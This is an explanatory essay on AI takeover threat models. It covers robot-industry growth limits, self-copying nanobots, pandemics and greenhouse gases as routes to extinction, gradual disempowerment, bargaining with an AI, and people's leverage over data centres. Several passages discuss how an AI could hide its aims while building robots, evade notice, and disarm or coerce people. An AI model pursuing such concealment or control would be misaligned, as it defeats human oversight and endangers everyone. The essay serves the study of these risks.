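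Batteries are less of a problem. The world makes about 2 billion kilowatt-hours of them a year, and 500 million robots, at an assumed 2 kilowatt-hours each, would take half of that. But if the last doubling took only three months, the robots would need batteries at twice the rate the world now makes them, and electric carmakers would be competing for the same supply.

Most robot motors contain magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China produces around 90% of these magnets. When China restricted magnet exports in April 2025, Elon Musk said the restrictions had affected production of Tesla's humanoid robot. Opening new rare-earth mines is slow, often taking more than a decade from discovery to first ore. An AI could speed up the planning and permitting, but workers or robots would still have to dig the mine.

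Chips would probably be the hardest part, as Turchin thought. Both the robots and the AI that controls them need chips. If each robot required as much computing power as a large language model uses now, a billion robots would also need an enormous number of data-centre chips, which a handful of factories make.

Denain and Rivière estimate that building a factory also takes time: at least six to nine months in China and at least two years in most Western countries, where converting a car plant instead can take six to ten months. Permits explain some of the difference. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states might have an advantage here because they can override local objections. Denain and Rivière also estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. At that ratio, making 500 million a year would require about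 1,000.

Skilled labour looks like a smaller obstacle, at least early on. Those 20 factories would need about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 staff to run them. Denain and Rivière think most staff would not need advanced skills and could train while the factories were being built.

Wartime production shows how quickly governments can expand an industry when money hardly matters. The growth figures below come from Denain and Rivière, and the doubling times are calculated from them.

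| Case | Growth in yearly output before | Growth during the emergency | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times a year | 2.8 times a year | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times | 5 months |
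| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7 times | 16 months |

So production has doubled every six months before, with human workers and 1940s technology. But that pace lasted only a few years, and the United States reached it partly by ending civilian car production in 1942 and moving the plants and workers to the war effort, which an economy can do only once. New plants took longer. Ford broke ground on its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941 and did not reach one bomber an hour until 1944. Thirteen doublings would have to continue long after the spare factories had run out, and no industry that makes large, complex machines has kept growing at wartime speed beyond that point.

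The wartime record therefore makes 13 years more plausible than three. It doesn't rule out three years, because factories have never before been able to manufacture workers. Even if they could, the limits on materials would still apply.

### Could an AI build its robots without anyone stopping it?

Turchin describes a dilemma for any AI without nanotechnology. A robot industry large enough to replace people would be visible, and people could attack it before it was finished. But an AI that killed people before the industry was finished would soon lose its electricity.

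Exponential growth makes this worse for the AI. Halfway through the 13.3 doublings there would be 10 million robots, only 1% of the final number (arithmetic). An industry of that size might pass as an ordinary business, but it would be much too small to replace human workers. By the time it could replace them, it would have hundreds of factories, along with mines and power lines that satellites could photograph. Turchin suggests building underground, but that would slow the buildup, and the AI would still have to explain the waste heat and deliveries.

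An AI might try to manage with fewer robots by using what people left behind. After a catastrophe, it could salvage parts from millions of cars and computers and take electricity from solar panels, which last 25 years or more. It could also make chips by slower, simpler methods that no company would find profitable. But the first robots would be wearing out in the meantime, and replacements built from scrap would probably be worse than the originals. A careful AI would presumably prefer to wait until its industry was complete.

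The best reply to Turchin's dilemma is that people may build the robots willingly because it is profitable. A $30,000 machine that could do most manual jobs would cost less than a year's wages in many countries, so companies would be eager to buy it. In *AI 2027*, the AI doesn't need to trick anyone into building the factories. Investors put in trillions of dollars, early backers become trillionaires, and people who have lost their jobs move to the factory zones for the high pay. A government that refused to allow the factories would fall behind its rivals. The AI's industry would then operate openly, and people would defend it as their own.

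This seems more realistic than a secret factory, and buyers in 2026 have already paid for tens of thousands of humanoids that do little useful work. The AI would still have to conceal its aims until enough robots were built, which would take 13 years with yearly doubling. During that time, millions of people would work beside the robots and could notice if something was wrong. Owners would also want to be able to switch their robots off, and the robots would run software from competing makers, so a single AI could not count on controlling them all. However, competition may be a weak protection, because two Chinese companies, AGIBOT and Unitree, shipped 55% of the world's humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, and the top five shipped 85%, according to Vedomosti.

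## Could nanobots be built and used as weapons?

Nobody can currently build the self-copying nanobots that kill everyone in some takeover stories, and the researchers who attempted a first step towards them made little progress. Living cells show that microscopic machines can copy themselves, so the idea doesn't break the laws of physics. But nobody knows whether machines much tougher and faster than cells are possible, or how quickly a superintelligent AI could invent them, which depends largely on how many experiments it would need.

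### What nanobots would do for an AI

A nanobot is a robot about as small as a bacterium, with parts measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Nanobots appear in takeover stories because, if they could copy themselves, this one hidden invention would accomplish all four tasks without the visible factories that ordinary robots need. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also notes that machinery on this scale might compute much better than today's chips. The first AI to build it could pull far ahead of its rivals.

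All of this depends on nanobots being able to copy themselves. If people had to make each one in a laboratory, someone could stop production by shutting the laboratory down.

### From Feynman to Drexler

In his 1959 talk "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that factories could build smaller factories, until tiny machines were arranging individual atoms. K. Eric Drexler developed this into a detailed proposal in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986). He described molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules precisely. He also warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust within days, a danger that came to be called "grey goo".

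Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), based on his doctoral thesis at MIT, describes a quite different design, a factory that might fit on a desk. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* explains that the factory would take in simple molecules made of common elements and, like a 3D printer, build whatever a data file specified. Drexler has asked people not to confuse this design with the earlier one, according to notes of a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2015) published.

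The chemistry inside would be mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would hold each molecule and push it against the exact spot where it should attach. Chemists normally mix substances and let the molecules collide at random until enough of them react.

### The debate between Drexler and Smalley

The best-known critic of this idea was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. He said that *Engines of Creation* had started his interest in nanotechnology, but he thought assemblers were physically impossible. In 2001 he wrote that putting every atom in its place would take "magic fingers". He argued that the fingers would be too fat to all fit around the spot where a reaction happens, because they would themselves be made of atoms, and too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and not come off.

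*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which the two men debated this. Drexler replied that his machines had no such fingers and would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in cells that build proteins) also do precise chemistry without fingers.

Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work only in water. A nanobot that used them could make the kinds of material found in living things, but not steel, copper or a silicon crystal. He asked whether Drexler had in mind a chemistry as precise as an enzyme's that needed no water and, if so, what it was.

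Drexler said that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors would bring the molecules together and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way. He expected that a robot arm could reliably control very few reactions.

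Drexler was right to reject Smalley's objection about fingers, since it attacked a design that Drexler never proposed. Smalley's last objection was harder to answer because it concerned how many reactions would work in practice, which only experiments could settle. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, accuracy or efficiency of such systems.

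### What happened in the laboratory

A few people have tried to build nanofactories. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, describes the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. The group chose diamond and similar carbon structures because few other materials seemed strong enough. It planned to demonstrate a single step of mechanosynthesis, then build complex structures, then run many tools in parallel, and finally make a factory that could build another factory. It hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

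Almost everyone in the project worked on theory. Stickiness was a real difficulty even without the fingers Smalley described. In one simulation, a tool had to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and then withdraw. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick and then ripping it away. Even with the better of two tools, the placement failed four times out of five, and two tools that touched each other could fuse. In a later, more advanced simulation, the tool succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

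Only one team, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham, did experiments. They spent ten months trying to image a diamond surface sharply enough to see its atoms, and got a few blurred pictures. Without such images, they could not have told whether an attempt to place carbon on the surface had worked. They switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare, and operated a tiny mechanical switch with the tip of a microscope. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing any carbon on diamond, though a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, has kept working on mechanosynthesis.

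This team got stuck on a practical problem that the theorists' calculations had not covered, though one team working for ten months can't show that something is impossible. In 2023, titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it ever came. Enthusiasts have a poor record of predicting when it will arrive. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that it would come by 2010.

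### How fast could self-copying machines spread?

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) works out what would limit the growth of a self-copying nanobot if someone did build one. "Ecophagy" is Freitas's term for machines eating the living world and turning it into copies of themselves.

He estimated that the simplest such machine would contain about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds, whereas the fastest bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes. Several things would slow the machines down in reality, but without those limits, the descendants of one machine could consume all life on Earth in two or three hours.

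- Distance. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to spread around the world from a single starting point, though much less if they started from many places.
- Scarce elements. Existing designs need more sulphur than living things contain, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower.
- Waste heat. This is the strictest limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. Machines that worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C would need about 20 months to finish. Faster ones would produce more heat and be easier to notice.

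Freitas and Merkle added in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that a real machine would probably wear out or suffer damage after making some number of copies, so growth would not continue indefinitely.

Freitas concluded that people could detect every case he examined early enough to respond. This is convincing for machines that eat the whole biosphere, but a weapon would not have to do that. In one of his examples, heat does not start to slow the machines until they weigh about 50 million tonnes in total. An AI using them only to kill people might stop them multiplying long before that, so they would never produce a noticeable amount of heat. Freitas agreed that deliberate attacks would be harder to deal with, and recommended intensive surveillance to catch the machines while they were still multiplying.

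Freitas's figures are also less reassuring for machines that use air and sunlight to copy themselves, as Yudkowsky's do. Air contains so little carbon dioxide that a machine with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre would need more than three hours to collect the carbon for one copy, but smaller machines would copy themselves faster. In his worst case, they would block out the Sun within two days, and instruments that measure sunlight would detect them only about three and a half hours before that happened. He thought sensitive dust monitors could give an earlier warning, and that it would be very difficult to build a machine almost entirely from the elements in air.

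A more basic problem with the defences he proposed is that they might be harder to build than the weapons, since they include fleets of nanobots that would filter the atmosphere and inspect living cells. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, endorsed Hal Finney's complaint that these defences would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, while the attacking machines in the paper could hardly match a green plant. Finney wrote that grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over before anyone had built the defences. Bradbury (2000) answered in the same online discussion that existing infrared sensors could find very small hot spots. That would help people detect the machines, but they would still need a way to destroy them. Freitas and Merkle wrote in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort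 to develop and deploy.

### Factories that need no self-copying machines

Drexler came to regret the attention that grey goo received. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing does not need self-copying machines. Drexler (2004) summarised the argument in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, saying that systems that don't copy themselves are simpler and more efficient. The machinery would be fixed in place inside a factory, like the machines in a car plant, and would not have to find food or carry its own blueprint.

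Such a factory could not replicate uncontrollably, because it would depend on outside supplies. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* says its version would need electricity, cooling and a feedstock such as natural gas. A grey goo accident is therefore very unlikely. Freitas had already reached the same view because a machine that could digest every kind of living matter would take a long and deliberate effort to design.

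However, an AI that wanted a weapon might make that effort. Drexler and Phoenix showed that manufacturers would have no reason to build free-roaming replicators, but Drexler accepted that physics allows them. Fixed nanofactories could also be dangerous, because they could produce ordinary weapons, robots and more nanofactories. An AI that controlled them could expand its industry much faster than robot makers can in 2026. Drexler complained that the fuss about grey goo had distracted people from strategic competition between countries, which seems a more realistic worry if the technology ever works.

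### Yudkowsky's shortcut through biology

Yudkowsky thinks that a superintelligence could skip most of the slow work by starting from biology. Cells already contain ribosomes, which build proteins from digital instructions encoded in genes. In his scenario, the AI designs proteins to serve as crude first tools and uses them to make tougher machinery. People do the laboratory work without knowing what it is for. Drexler had also proposed starting with molecular machines that work in liquid and using them to build better ones, but he expected this to take a large engineering programme.

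Yudkowsky argues that the tougher machines should be possible because evolution has explored so few designs. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful immediately, and it has produced cells in which weak forces hold many of the parts together. An engineer could instead use the strong covalent bonds found in diamond.

Several critics have challenged the chemistry. As titotal points out, biology already uses covalent bonds, which join the atoms in every protein. *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* argues that diamond can grow only from highly reactive substances, and that making these takes extreme conditions inside a large container, which a microscopic machine can't provide. Bones evolved to use calcium phosphate rather than diamond because the ingredients of calcium phosphate dissolve in water and proteins can carry them. *grey goo is unlikely* makes similar objections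 to other designs. For example, a tiny machine can't keep one part much hotter than another, and a machine made of rare elements would soon run out of them, just as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae.

Most of this counts against diamond in particular. In a reply to titotal, Yudkowsky said that he now usually talks about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" makes people focus on the lack of a known way to build with diamond. But a commenter called Muireall noted a drawback to giving up diamond, whose stiffness was supposed to let machines work with atomic precision. Softer machines would depend on chance collisions and constant repair, and would end up resembling ordinary life.

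### Could a superintelligence do without experiments?

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied to titotal that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could build a nanofactory within a few years, not how slowly human scientists were progressing. If the superintelligences needed ten years or more, he wrote, they would probably have better ways to take over.

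| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying nanofactory made of diamond-like material possible? | About 80% | 0% to 10% |
| Is some self-copying machine better than existing microbes possible, in any material? | About 95% | Above 95%, but perhaps not much better |
| Could a million superintelligences build a powerful one within a few years? | About 50% | Probably not |

Kokotajlo admitted that he had more or less made up his 50% estimate, and said that titotal's numbers were no better founded. They agreed that a galaxy full of superintelligences, given a million years, would succeed in building nanobots if they were possible at all. So they disagreed mainly about how much of the work an AI could do by thought and simulation, and how much would require experiments.

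titotal expects experiments to be the bottleneck. The equations that govern atoms are too hard to solve exactly for anything large, so simulations rely on approximations, and good ones can take days or weeks even on a supercomputer. Someone then has to check the results in a laboratory, where people order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed. An AI that employed people for this would have to work at their pace. An AI that wanted to avoid people would first have to build an automated laboratory, which would itself take people and probably years. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* reaches the same conclusion, that the AI could not do it without the best human-run laboratories.

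Kokotajlo thought that an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most, if a whole country was working for the AI. He also doubted that relying on human labor would slow it down much, because the AIs would do all the thinking. titotal answered that somebody in that country would surely warn the rest of the world, and that a million superintelligences might not cooperate.

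AI's record in biology partly supports both sides. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took a few years to solve by computation a problem that people had failed to solve for half a century. But it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over decades. No comparable dataset exists for mechanosynthesis, so an AI would have to produce the data first. titotal was writing in 2023, when AI helped him mainly with coding and grant applications. AI systems can now do far more of a scientist's desk work, but someone still has to prepare the samples.

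Even a superintelligence would probably need an experimental programme, with equipment and staff that people could notice. No one knows how long this would take. Ben Snodin, who has studied the risks of advanced nanotechnology, commented that the technology would probably come relatively late among a superintelligent AI's inventions, though perhaps still soon in calendar time. By then, an AI might have easier ways to take control.

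### What exists in 2025 and 2026

Real nanotechnology has made impressive progress, but not much of it towards machines that copy themselves.

Scientists have moved single atoms since 1989, when IBM researchers began spelling out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. The Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing now places phosphorus atoms in silicon to make experimental quantum processors, and reported one with 11 qubits in December 2025. Placing atoms this way is slow and requires a large microscope. At one atom a minute, placing the 70 million atoms of Freitas's simplest replicator would take about 133 years. The atoms would also have to form a solid machine, and Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used these microscopes to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure.

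DNA nanorobots are closer to what the name suggests. Researchers fold strands of DNA into boxes, hinges and tweezers that change shape when they meet a particular molecule, and one such device has slowed tumour growth in mice. In 2023 a team that included scientists from New York University described DNA machines that grip smaller pieces of DNA and join them together, and can copy themselves this way. But the researchers supplied the pieces ready-made and drove each round of copying with temperature changes and ultraviolet light. The machines could not have found materials or energy outside the laboratory.

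Some microrobots have onboard computers, but they are much bigger than nanobots. In December 2025, researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented a swimming robot, about 0.2 by 0.3 by 0.05 millimetres, that runs on light, senses temperature and follows a program. Its volume is about three million times that of a typical bacterium (our calculation). It is made with the same kind of equipment as computer chips. Other microrobots have no computer or engine. A team at ETH Zurich has used large magnets outside the body to steer magnetic capsules through the blood vessels of pigs.

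AI protein design is the advance most relevant to Yudkowsky's shortcut. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins that don't exist in nature. AI programs have made this work much faster, but most of their designs still fail. In tests of one leading program, published in 2023, about 19% of the proteins designed to stick to a target did so. That is a very good rate for drug research, where a laboratory can test a hundred candidates and keep the best. But if a machine needed 20 new parts and each had an independent 19% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked at the first attempt would be less than one in a hundred trillion. The designers would have to test and fix parts along the way. They also rely on living cells, or machinery taken from cells, to make the proteins.

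### What living cells prove

The best argument that nanobots are possible is that microbes are already tiny self-replicating machines. An alga can be a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, run on sunlight and copy itself from simple ingredients, so the general claim that tiny machines can't replicate is wrong.

The existence of cells does not show that anyone could design such a machine from scratch. In 2016 American researchers made a bacterium with only 473 genes, the fewest of any organism that can grow by itself in a laboratory. They removed genes from an existing species until it could lose no more and still grow, and they did not know what 149 of the remaining genes did. The finished bacterium needed a rich broth of nutrients to survive. Scientists who can't fully explain the simplest cell they have made are very far from designing a better one by thought alone, although a superintelligence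 might understand cells much better than they do.

Cells are also only weak evidence that something much better is possible. Living things have competed for billions of years to grow faster and survive in more places, and none can digest everything. Evolution does miss good designs. For example, no animal has wheels to roll on. But a free-living nanobot would face many of the same limits on energy, heat and materials that life does, whoever designed it.

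An AI could instead build something much like a living organism. This would be the most plausible kind of nanobot, but it would be a biological weapon and would accomplish fewer of the four tasks. Turchin counts programmed organisms as a form of nanotechnology, but notes that an AI could not move its own computation into them. The AI would still need chips, power stations and something to maintain them, so it would have to build robots anyway.

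## Would an AI need weapons of war at all?

An AI that wanted to kill everyone might rely mainly on disease, which could kill far more people than missiles or drones for much less money. An AI might also gain control without a war if people gradually handed their work, governments and armies over to machines. It might then have no reason to kill anybody. Weapons would matter most while people could still resist a takeover.

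### Disease instead of drones

In his 2018 paper on drones, Turchin wrote that biological weapons could be thousands of times cheaper than a drone force large enough to kill everyone. He thought superpowers might still rely less on biological weapons because they are hard to control. An AI can't fall ill, so it would have less reason to hold back.

Turchin also compared the targets different weapons would reach. Nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, while a disease could spread to vulnerable people in remote places. Drones fall somewhere in between, since they can attack people who are scattered or lightly protected.

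Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that the RAND researchers did not expect nuclear war to cause extinction, but thought an AI could plausibly cause it with a pandemic. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find a way to infect them or kill them by other means. In *AI 2027*, drones kill the survivors.

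A pathogen would help much less with the other three tasks of a lethal takeover. It takes time to spread, so submarine crews could stay healthy long enough to strike back, and a team of healthy soldiers could still blow up a data centre. An AI that wanted to survive would also need robots ready to replace the workers who died.

RAND also found a route to extinction that involves no weapon. Some industrial gases warm the planet much more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, so isolation would not protect anyone. But the AI would have to direct a large industrial effort and hide it from international monitoring, so it would need a great deal of power before it started.

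### Losing control without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if no AI ever tried to seize it. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. The paper gives more weight to a less visible reason, which is that these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

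In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. Companies therefore mostly pay people to make things that other people want. If AI could do the work more cheaply, people would lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what companies make. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to competitors that didn't. Governments would collect more of their taxes from AI businesses and have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens.

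Each of these losses would make the others harder to reverse. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying against rules that protected human jobs. A government could tax the companies and support the unemployed, but citizens would then rely for their income on a government that no longer depended on them.

At first, people might grow richer while gradually losing influence. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could not afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

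Weapons matter in this account because people who were losing everything might revolt. A government that mistreats its soldiers and police, or the communities they come from, risks being overthrown. Soldiers can also refuse orders, which Davidson and colleagues see as a main check on coups. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grew. Autonomous weapons could then make the loss of control permanent by making revolt hopeless, even if they never attacked anyone.

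### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, who worked on the coup research, finds the argument only partly convincing. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he points out that people who lose their wages can still own shares and other assets. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax them. Because ownership is so unequal, he expects power to end up with a few people rather than with AIs.

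Davidson also doubts that the leaders of the main governments and AI companies would lose control if AI were well aligned. There are only dozens of them, and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time to cooperate. If the advisers were not truthful, the danger would come from AI with the wrong goals, which is the more familiar takeover problem. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

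These are good objections to the economic part of the argument, but ownership protects people only while someone enforces it. Shareholders rely on courts and police, and if machines replaced them, even the richest people would depend on those machines continuing to respect property.

Davidson adds that a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar objection from sociology. He says gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, so society in these scenarios slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He finds this implausible. He expects political movements for and against AI, and thinks the worst disruption might come from people anticipating very powerful AI before it exists.

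Kulveit and colleagues considered whether people would notice the process and stop it. They answered that any company or country that holds back alone loses out to its competitors, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. The two positions are compatible, since people might resist fiercely and still lose. But if Jedlička is right that there would be conflict, the gradual route would be less peaceful than it sounds, and a side with automated police and soldiers would have a large advantage.

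### Why might an AI spare people?

An AI that had taken control would not necessarily want to kill anyone. People could be useful to it, at least until robots could do their work, and sparing them might help it keep human allies.

An AI might also give up very little by sparing people. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humanity, mainly because keeping the Earth livable would delay its expansion into space by perhaps a month. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods. Even a very slight preference for keeping people alive could therefore be enough for an AI to spare them.

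Christiano was replying to Nate Soares, whose essay *But why would the AI kill us?* is about an AI that does not care about people at all. Soares argues that such an AI would use plants, animals and people as a source of energy, and that the Earth would freeze if it also captured the Sun's energy. He also argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

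The argument about rivals is strongest while an AI is weak, because people might still switch it off or train a competitor that could defeat it. But this is also when the AI most needs people to keep the power on and make chips. It would have good reason to disarm them and take control of the few factories that make advanced chips. Doing so could prevent a rival without killing eight billion people. A very powerful AI could watch everyone. One commenter on Soares's essay thought that several AI guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive.

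Soares acknowledged that his essay does not show that an AI would be completely indifferent to people. His separate reason for believing this is that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as giving it the right goals. Christiano thinks AI preferences will probably be too messy for anyone to be that confident. He still put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at nearer 50% than 1%. He thinks the most likely causes are wars between AIs that need resources quickly and killings by weak AIs that have no safer way to stop people resisting.

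In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He attributed around 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to the AIs' industry destroying the conditions people need to live, 4 to AIs that want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and 5 to the takeover itself.

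Weapons would matter most in the takeover itself. Greenblatt thinks the takeover adds little to the risk of extinction and that industrial expansion is the greater threat to the species. But he guessed that the takeover would kill about a quarter of people on average, or roughly two billion, if industrial expansion had not already caused extinction. He calls his notes "low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

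### Could people and an AI make a deal?

War destroys things that both sides want, so each side should usually prefer a deal. Suppose an AI and humanity are competing for resources worth 100, the AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 in the fighting whoever wins. The AI can expect to gain 60 − 10 = 50 from war, and humanity 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives the AI between 50 and 70, and humanity the rest, would leave both sides better off than fighting.

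*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) uses this kind of bargaining model to explain why a deal might fail. One reason is that the sides may disagree about who would win. If people in the example wrongly believed they had a 70% chance of winning, they would expect 60 from war and demand at least that much. The AI would still demand at least 50, so the two demands would add up to more than the 100 available. Goldstein thinks such mistakes are especially likely because people struggle to measure what an AI can do or understand how it works.

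The other reason is that the two sides may be unable to trust each other to keep a promise. If the AI's chance of winning were going to rise to 90% next year, it could then expect 80 from war and would have little reason to honour a deal that gave it 60. Knowing this, people might choose to fight while they still had a 40% chance.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest giving AIs basic private-law rights, such as the rights to own property and enforce contracts, so that humans and AIs would both gain more from trade than from violence. They call these rights "not a panacea" and identify many ways catastrophic conflict could still break out. The proposal also has a drawback if Kulveit and colleagues are right, because AIs that owned property could keep what they earned, and income would no longer go only to people.

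Bargaining also depends on who controls the weapons. People who could still shut down data centres would have something to offer an AI in exchange for peace. Humans would have much less to bargain with if they had already handed their armed forces to AI.

### After control is lost, there is no hurry

RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone, and mostly found that this would be very hard. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on extinction risks, replied that an AI could take control without killing everyone. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want, but show enough strength to make people stop resisting. The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI that gained control this way could then take as long as it liked to kill people,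 by whatever means it chose.

The example makes conquest look easier than it was. German troops had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days, and they threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch surrendered to an army that could carry out its threats. An AI would need comparable force, or would have to convince people that it had such force.

In a discussion of the reply, its author added that an AI in control could order some people to kill others, and that many genocides have needed only simple technology. The German occupation of the Netherlands also supports this. The German authorities used population registers, the Dutch police and ordinary trains to deport Jews to camps, and about 102,000 of the country's 140,000 Jews were murdered. But thousands survived in hiding, often because others helped them. The occupation also ended after five years because outside armies defeated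 Germany, and in a worldwide takeover there would be none.

Genocides are an incomplete model for extinction because one group of people carries them out against another. An AI that used human killers would eventually have to kill them too, and they might realise this. Machines would remove that difficulty. They would not have to kill each person directly, since they could starve people by guarding food stores and stopping anyone from leaving.

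The Observatory's reply shows that RAND's findings about nuclear weapons offer little reassurance if an AI can gain control first. It does not refute those findings, since RAND set out to answer a narrower question. The years of drone production needed to kill everyone also matter much less to an AI that has centuries and faces no organised resistance. The harder question is then how an AI could gain and keep control.

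### When would autonomous weapons be decisive?

Autonomous weapons would matter most to an AI that was strong enough to challenge governments but could still lose. If armies had replaced most of their soldiers with machines, control of those machines could decide the outcome within days, whether the AI used them to fight or only to threaten.

Weapons of war would be useful but not essential to an AI that relied mainly on disease or human allies. It could use them, for example, to put down revolts or search for people who had isolated themselves. For an AI that needed human workers, machines that could keep people under guard might be more useful than machines that could kill them.

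An AI would not need weapons of war if people willingly gave it control and never tried to take it back. Such weapons would also matter little to a superintelligence that could invent something much better, or to an AI that wanted everyone dead, did not mind being destroyed and had a sufficiently lethal pathogen.

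## What could people do to stop an armed AI?

People would have their best chance of stopping an armed AI while it still ran in buildings they could find and needed human workers to maintain it. If it had already spread around the world and could maintain itself, no known measure would reliably stop it, and the most drastic ones would do people enormous harm. Their chances would therefore depend heavily on how early they noticed the danger and whether other AI systems helped them.

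### What an AI depends on

Large AI models run on specialised chips, and many of those chips are in data centres too big to hide. Epoch AI's database *AI data centers* draws on satellite images and permits. In September 2026, it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. When the database started in late 2025, 13 large American sites held about 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

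Ownership is even more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five are American, so the US government could in principle switch off most of the world's AI chips by giving orders to five companies. The orders would not cover Chinese sites, though Huawei's site in Horinger has only about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

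Even so, a lot of computing power would remain. In Karnofsky's example, 300 million copies of an AI run at once. If those copies had been using all the world's AI chips and lost 71% of the chips, 87 million copies would still be running (29% of 300 million).

An AI also needs electricity, repairs and new chips, and some of these losses would hurt it sooner than others. If a data centre loses grid power, its backup generators usually have enough fuel for a day or two. Without repairs, the data centre might decline over months, and without new chips, over years. People would therefore want to cut the power in an emergency, while refusing to supply labour or chips would matter more in a long standoff.

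People would lose this leverage once AI became what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she defines self-sufficient AI as AI with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing without any human labour. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, thought this plausible within five to ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who debated her, suggested it could take 50 years or longer, according to PulseAugur's *AI experts clash on timeline for self-sufficient AI*.

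Until then, an AI's need for human workers protects people better against extinction than against losing control, because the AI could force them to work, as Clymer's AI does.

### RAND's last resorts

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered a much later stage, when the AI has spread across the world's computers or is about to, can survive without human maintainers and threatens people on a huge scale. He looked only for technical measures that could work worldwide and that the United States could take quickly and alone. This ruled out cutting power to particular data centres, bombing power stations, and trying to deter or persuade the AI. He examined three options.

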